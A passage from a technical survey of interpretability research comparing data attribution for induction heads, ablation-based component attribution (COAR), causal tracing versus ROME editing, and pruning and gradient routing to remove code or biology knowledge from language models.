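Here ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss over all the data. If the loss is sharply curved in some direction, z can hardly move the weights in that direction, because even a small move would noticeably raise the loss on the other examples.

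Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, apply this to a single component. They replace the usual loss on test text with a function f that measures how well the component does its job, and use only the component's own weights θ_c:

$$I(z) = -\,\nabla_{\theta_c} \ell(z)^{\top}\, \hat{H}_c^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_c} f$$

For an induction head, f could be the prefix-matching score. A positive influence then means that giving the training example z more weight should strengthen the head. The exact Hessian H is too large to invert, so it is approximated layer by layer from covariance matrices like those of Merullo and colleagues.

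Chen and colleagues calculated the influence of every training sequence during the period when induction heads form in four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. The most influential sequences were highly repetitive, including XML files, LaTeX, database records and meaningless repeated strings. The top 10 percent accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. Induction heads shared many of these sequences with one another but far fewer with other heads.

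They then retrained the models through this period. Leaving out the most influential sequences, at most 10 percent of the data, delayed or weakened the heads, while duplicating those sequences made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random sequences had little effect. Chen and colleagues conclude that the influential sequences are necessary for the heads to develop, but their results support a weaker claim, that these sequences mainly affect how quickly the heads form. The heads eventually reached similar scores with or without them, and the scores rose noticeably even when 95 percent of sequences did not contribute to training.

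Chen and colleagues also had a language model describe the repetitive structures and write programs to generate more of them. Adding the generated text raised induction scores by 10 to 16 percent. In the 160-million-parameter model, text based on the smallest model's influential sequences raised the score by 9.8 percent, while text based on the 160-million-parameter model's own sequences raised it by only 2.6 percent. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the same structures matter at every size. It also suggests that precise influence scores for a particular head may matter less than finding generally repetitive text.

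In-context learning, measured by the difference in loss between early and late tokens, rose and fell with the induction heads. Chen and colleagues treat this as causal evidence that the heads produce in-context learning, though they accept that other factors may contribute. Repetitive training text could separately improve both the heads and in-context learning, so a stronger test would also ablate the heads in the retrained models.

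### What each method reports about the same head

| Method | What it varies | What it reports about an induction head | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | The head's output, with all weights fixed | How much worse the model predicts repeated text without it | The replacement value removes information without misleading later layers |
| Susceptibility | The head's weights, in small steps around their trained values | Which tokens it expresses or suppresses relative to other heads | The sampling covers the nearby weights, the data shift is small, and real training favours the same weights as the probability formula |
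| Component influence | The weight of each training sequence, by calculation only | Which sequences strengthen it | Training is close to a minimum, the change is small, and the rest of the network stays fixed |

The three methods can give different answers even when they all work as intended. Baker and colleagues compared susceptibilities with zero ablation for two heads, on code and on mathematics problems, and found almost no correlation between the two across tokens. For another head, the susceptibilities on a legal text clearly marked repeated sequences as suppressed, but the changes in loss after ablation did not. These results are compatible because suppression here means that small changes to the head's weights that harm the model overall tend to help on those tokens. Zero ablation is a single large change to the head's output, which may not help on the same tokens.

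In the two retraining experiments, Wang and Murfet almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, while Chen and colleagues only delayed them, probably because Wang and Murfet removed more of the relevant data. They removed the training signal from the relevant tokens wherever they occurred, throughout training. Chen and colleagues left out at most a tenth of the sequences during a limited period, and the remaining text still contained plenty of repetition.

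The influence calculation assumes that training is near a minimum, which is doubtful while induction heads are forming, since the model is still improving quickly. The retraining tests are therefore much stronger evidence than the influence scores. Chen and colleagues ran these tests only on the four small models. For OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, they only calculated influence scores and inspected the top sequences.

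Training data that shapes a previous-token head also affects the induction head that relies on it. An influence score computed using only the induction head's own weights leaves out this effect, because the calculation treats the previous-token head as fixed. Chen and colleagues considered adding up influence along the whole path, but then they could not have told which of the two heads a sequence had affected.

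## Do the measurements predict the effects of editing a model?

A researcher who knows which components a model's low loss on German text depends on should be able to predict the effect of a new change to the model, such as ablating an untested combination of components. If an attribution leads to wrong predictions, it is missing something, even if its list of important components looks sensible.

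### Predicting unseen ablations

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, built a method around this test. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), ablates a random subset of components, records the model's output on one example, and repeats this many thousands of times. It then fits a linear model to the results:

$$\hat{f}(z, S) = b_z + \sum_{i \notin S} w_{z,i}$$

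Here S is the set of ablated components (those whose weights are set to zero), f̂ is the predicted output on example z, and w_{z,i} is the estimated contribution of component i. The output is the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit of any wrong answer.

Shah and colleagues used 64,512 components of GPT-2, each a single vector of weights. In each of 200,000 trials, they ablated a random 2.5 percent of the components and measured the average output over the tokens of a children's story. They then drew new random subsets and compared the predicted outputs with the real ones. The table gives the average correlation across examples, and for the image models it also includes two simpler ways to estimate the contributions.

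| Model and data | Share ablated | COAR | Ablating one component at a time | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small photographs | 10% | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet photographs | 5% | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet photographs | 5% | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| GPT-2, children's stories | 2.5% | 0.85 | – | – |
| Phi-2, yes/no questions | 2.5% | 0.66 | – | – |

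A correlation of 0.85 means the predictions account for about 72 percent of the variation between ablations. It does not show that the predicted changes are the right size, because halving them all would leave the correlation the same.

The test also favours COAR, which learned from random subsets like the ones it had to predict. Single ablations would do better at predicting single ablations. Because the effects of separate removals do not add up, a component's estimated contribution depends on how much of the network is missing. In the earlier example of two backups, removing A raises the loss by 0.1 nats if B is present and by 0.9 if B is gone. If each component is missing with probability α, the regression gives A a contribution of

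$$(1-\alpha)\times 0.1 + \alpha \times 0.9$$

This is 0.14 nats at α = 0.05 and 0.5 nats at α = 0.5, where it equals the Shapley value. Contributions fitted at one value of α should therefore predict less accurately at another. For the ResNet-50, the correlation fell from 0.65 in tests with 5 percent of the components ablated to 0.48 with 10 percent.

Shah and colleagues also used the contributions to choose edits. To make the ResNet-50 forget the class "chain-link fence", they looked for filters that mattered much more for pictures of these fences than for other pictures. Setting 8 of the 22,720 filters to zero cut accuracy on the class from 66 to 20 percent and left overall accuracy about the same. The edit also worked on sketches, where accuracy on fences fell from 54.9 to 27.5 percent while the average over all classes stayed at 24.5 percent. This is a harder test than predicting the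 effects of random ablations, because it requires finding a few unusual components. They edited only image classifiers, so their language-model results cover only prediction.

### Locating a fact and rewriting it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested a different kind of edit and got a much less encouraging result. They studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly. To locate each fact, they added noise to the embeddings of its subject, then restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers to their values from a clean run. Their score was the share of the lost probability that came back:

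$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

For example, a model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city where the Space Needle is, and 0.001 after the noise. If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.46, their tracing effect would be about 0.5.

Next, they used ROME, an editing method that changes one MLP weight matrix, to make the model state a falsehood, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. If a fact is easiest to rewrite where the model stores it, edits should work best at layers with large tracing effects. At layer 6, which ROME's developers had chosen because of average tracing results, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit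 success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

Those percentages make the result look more decisive than it is. ROME's average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation to predict. Much of the 94.7 percent probably reflects the contrast between the last layer and the rest. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing the fact and strengthening it. In these tests, the layer explained only 58.5 percent of the variance on average, and adding the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2 percentage points, though much of the variance was still unexplained. Locating facts by zeroing internal values instead of restoring them led to the same conclusion.

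Hase and colleagues argue that the best place to edit a fact can differ from the place that carries it when the model recalls it. Tracing is used to find only the second, so they do not conclude that the tracing results are false. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong enough edit to the weights at layer 6 might override information that layers 16 to 20 normally supply. They offer this as a hypothesis and did not test it.

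Shah and colleagues think the value of locating a behaviour depends on how well the method captures causes and on how hard the edit is. The kind of edit probably matters too. Their edits were ablations, the same intervention they used to estimate the contributions. ROME writes new content into the weights, and the tracing experiment doesn't measure how a layer responds to that. A loss gap for German is therefore better evidence about what further ablations will do than about where to add new German vocabulary.

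### Pruning code and keeping other text

If a model's neurons are specialised enough, a researcher should be able to delete a whole category of ability. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried this with computer code. They scored each neuron n by its average absolute activation on the two kinds of text:

$$\text{score}(n) = \frac{\text{average } |\text{activation}| \text{ on code}}{\text{average } |\text{activation}| \text{ on other text} + \epsilon}$$

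where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. They deleted the 2 percent of MLP neurons with the highest scores, recalculated the scores in the damaged model, and repeated this until no MLP neurons were left. Recalculating helps to catch backups that become active only after earlier deletions.

In OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta, accuracy at predicting the next token of code had fallen by about 35 percent when accuracy on other text had fallen by 5 percent, and by about 80 percent when accuracy on other text had fallen by 20 percent. Perplexity rose 64-fold on code when it doubled on other text, which corresponds to increases in loss of 4.2 and 0.7 nats.

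To check that accuracy on code was not just easier to damage, Pochinkov and Schoots also ran the procedure in reverse, deleting neurons that were more active on other text while trying to preserve accuracy on code. Accuracy again fell more on the text they were trying to remove, which makes the two results a double dissociation. But the reverse task was less reliable, and some ways of choosing neurons in the attention layers did worse than random deletion.

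The separation also varied between models. At the most favourable point in the pruning, the drop on code exceeded the drop on other text by 59.6 points in OPT-1.3B but by only 46.2 in Pythia 1.4B. Pythia's developers trained it without dropout, and Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialised. But the models also differ in other ways, including their activation functions, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of dropout.

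They did not test how quickly the pruned models could relearn code. Relearning speed matters because high loss right after pruning can mean either that the knowledge is gone or that the model has temporarily lost access to it.

### Why skills resist clean pruning

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) wanted to make a smaller, specialised model by keeping one skill and discarding the rest. They began with small networks trained to compute whether certain groups of bits contained an odd or even number of 1s. Each network learned two families of tasks, each with three simple tasks and one that combined them.

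Michaud and colleagues pruned the neurons that mattered least to the combined task of one family. Accuracy on that task fell quickly, but a little further training on it restored the accuracy. In many networks, further training could also partly restore the other family's combined task, even after they had pruned as much as they could without losing the task they wanted to keep. The two tasks shared neurons, so keeping one preserved part of the other. The amount of sharing depended heavily on the random starting weights, and in some networks further training could not restore the unwanted task.

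A separate experiment suggests one reason why skills share parts of a network. Of 40 networks trained on four simple tasks together with their combination, 27 learned the combination. None of the 40 trained on the combination alone learned it, even after two billion examples. The harder skill seems to build on mechanisms that the simpler ones create, so it may not have a separate set of neurons. Michaud and colleagues stress that this task is contrived and that the effect may be weaker in real data.

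They then pruned Llama 3.2 1B to keep only its ability to predict Python code. Just after pruning, removing the components with the smallest estimated effects on Python did less damage than removing random ones. Further training on Python eliminated the difference. In a run that removed half of the neurons and a fifth of the residual stream's dimensions, the model pruned by estimated effect returned to the original loss of about 1.3 nats after 5,365 steps. The randomly pruned model had a loss of 1.301 at the same step.

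Michaud and colleagues take this as a sign that Llama's neurons do not divide into Python and non-Python groups, at least not groups that their estimates can find. The estimates are a weak point because, on a logarithmic scale, their correlation with the measured effects of ablation was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for dimensions of the residual stream. The choice of dimensions was therefore hardly better informed than a random one. The study also measured loss only on Python, so it can't show whether pruning removed other skills.

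Training can make the skills easier to separate. Michaud and colleagues trained their small networks further on the task they wanted to keep, with a penalty that pushes all of a neuron's weights to zero together:

$$L_{\text{penalised}} = L + \lambda \sum_{\text{neurons } g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

where θ_i are the weights of neuron g and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the network they show, they could then prune more neurons without harming the chosen task, and further training no longer brought back the unwanted one.

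### Confining a category to chosen parameters

A more direct approach is to decide before training which parameters will learn a category of text. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) let the whole network take part in every prediction but restrict which parameters learn from which text. In a 0.7-billion-parameter model, they chose 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine". On these tokens, they blocked the training signal in the first eight layers except through 80 chosen MLP neurons per layer.

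After training, they ablated the chosen neurons. They then trained the model for 32 steps on ordinary web text to repair general damage. Finally, they trained it for up to 20 steps on two biology documents to see how easily it would relearn.

| Test text | Loss, intact | Loss, ablated | Loss after repair and relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology documents | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| Biology documents, without the 20 tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
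| Ordinary web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

Ablation alone raised the loss more on ordinary text (1.94 nats) than on biology (1.69 nats), so judged by the loss gap, these neurons would not look specific to biology. This is probably because routing kept virology out of the other neurons in those layers but did not keep ordinary text out of the chosen ones. The gap was larger on biology only after the repair, when it was 0.18 nats, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text. The gap on biology was nearly as large without the 20 tokens, so the chosen neurons had learned more than the words used to train them.

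In the Wikipedia experiment described earlier, Shilov and colleagues tried to limit the damage that ablation does to predictions on other text. Articles on biology could update only one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched those parts off during training, so the rest of the network learned to predict without them. Ablation therefore put the model in a state it had already been trained in, which probably helps explain why it did so little harm to predictions on unrelated subjects.

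To test whether ablation had removed the knowledge, they trained the ablated model on an even mix of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of a normal model. They compared it with models trained without the biology articles, and with RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal representations of unwanted text.

| Method | Steps to relearn biology | Biology tokens used |
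|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Biology articles left out of training | 325 | 85 million |
| Biology, medicine, chemistry and environment left out | 350 | 92 million |
| Biology confined, then ablated | 350 | 92 million |

After the part of the network that held its biology knowledge was ablated, the model took as long to relearn biology as a model never trained on biology or the neighbouring subjects took to learn it. The ablated model started from a higher loss, which may explain some of the delay, but the contrast with RMU is still strong evidence that little biology knowledge remained elsewhere in the network.

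Because the researchers control which parameters learn from the labelled data, they can also measure how much learning happens elsewhere. Shilov and colleagues did this in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories. They confined learning from labelled Spanish text to one set of parameters, but left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled, so that it could update any parameter. After they ablated the Spanish parameters, the model predicted Spanish about as well as a normal model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, 0.7 percent of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network.

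Cloud and colleagues call the underlying effect *absorption*. Training on labelled text makes the chosen region useful for that kind of text. The model then uses the region on similar unlabelled text, so the remaining errors do little to train other parameters to do the same thing. Measurements of the training signal support this account, since Spanish text mainly updated the Spanish region even when Shilov and colleagues blocked no updates.

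These models are small, and ordinary training does not separate knowledge so neatly. But researchers could use them to test methods that search for important components. For example, they could run COAR or attribution patching on a model with a known biology region and count how many of the designated neurons the method finds, much as Chang and colleagues did with sentences planted in a few neurons.
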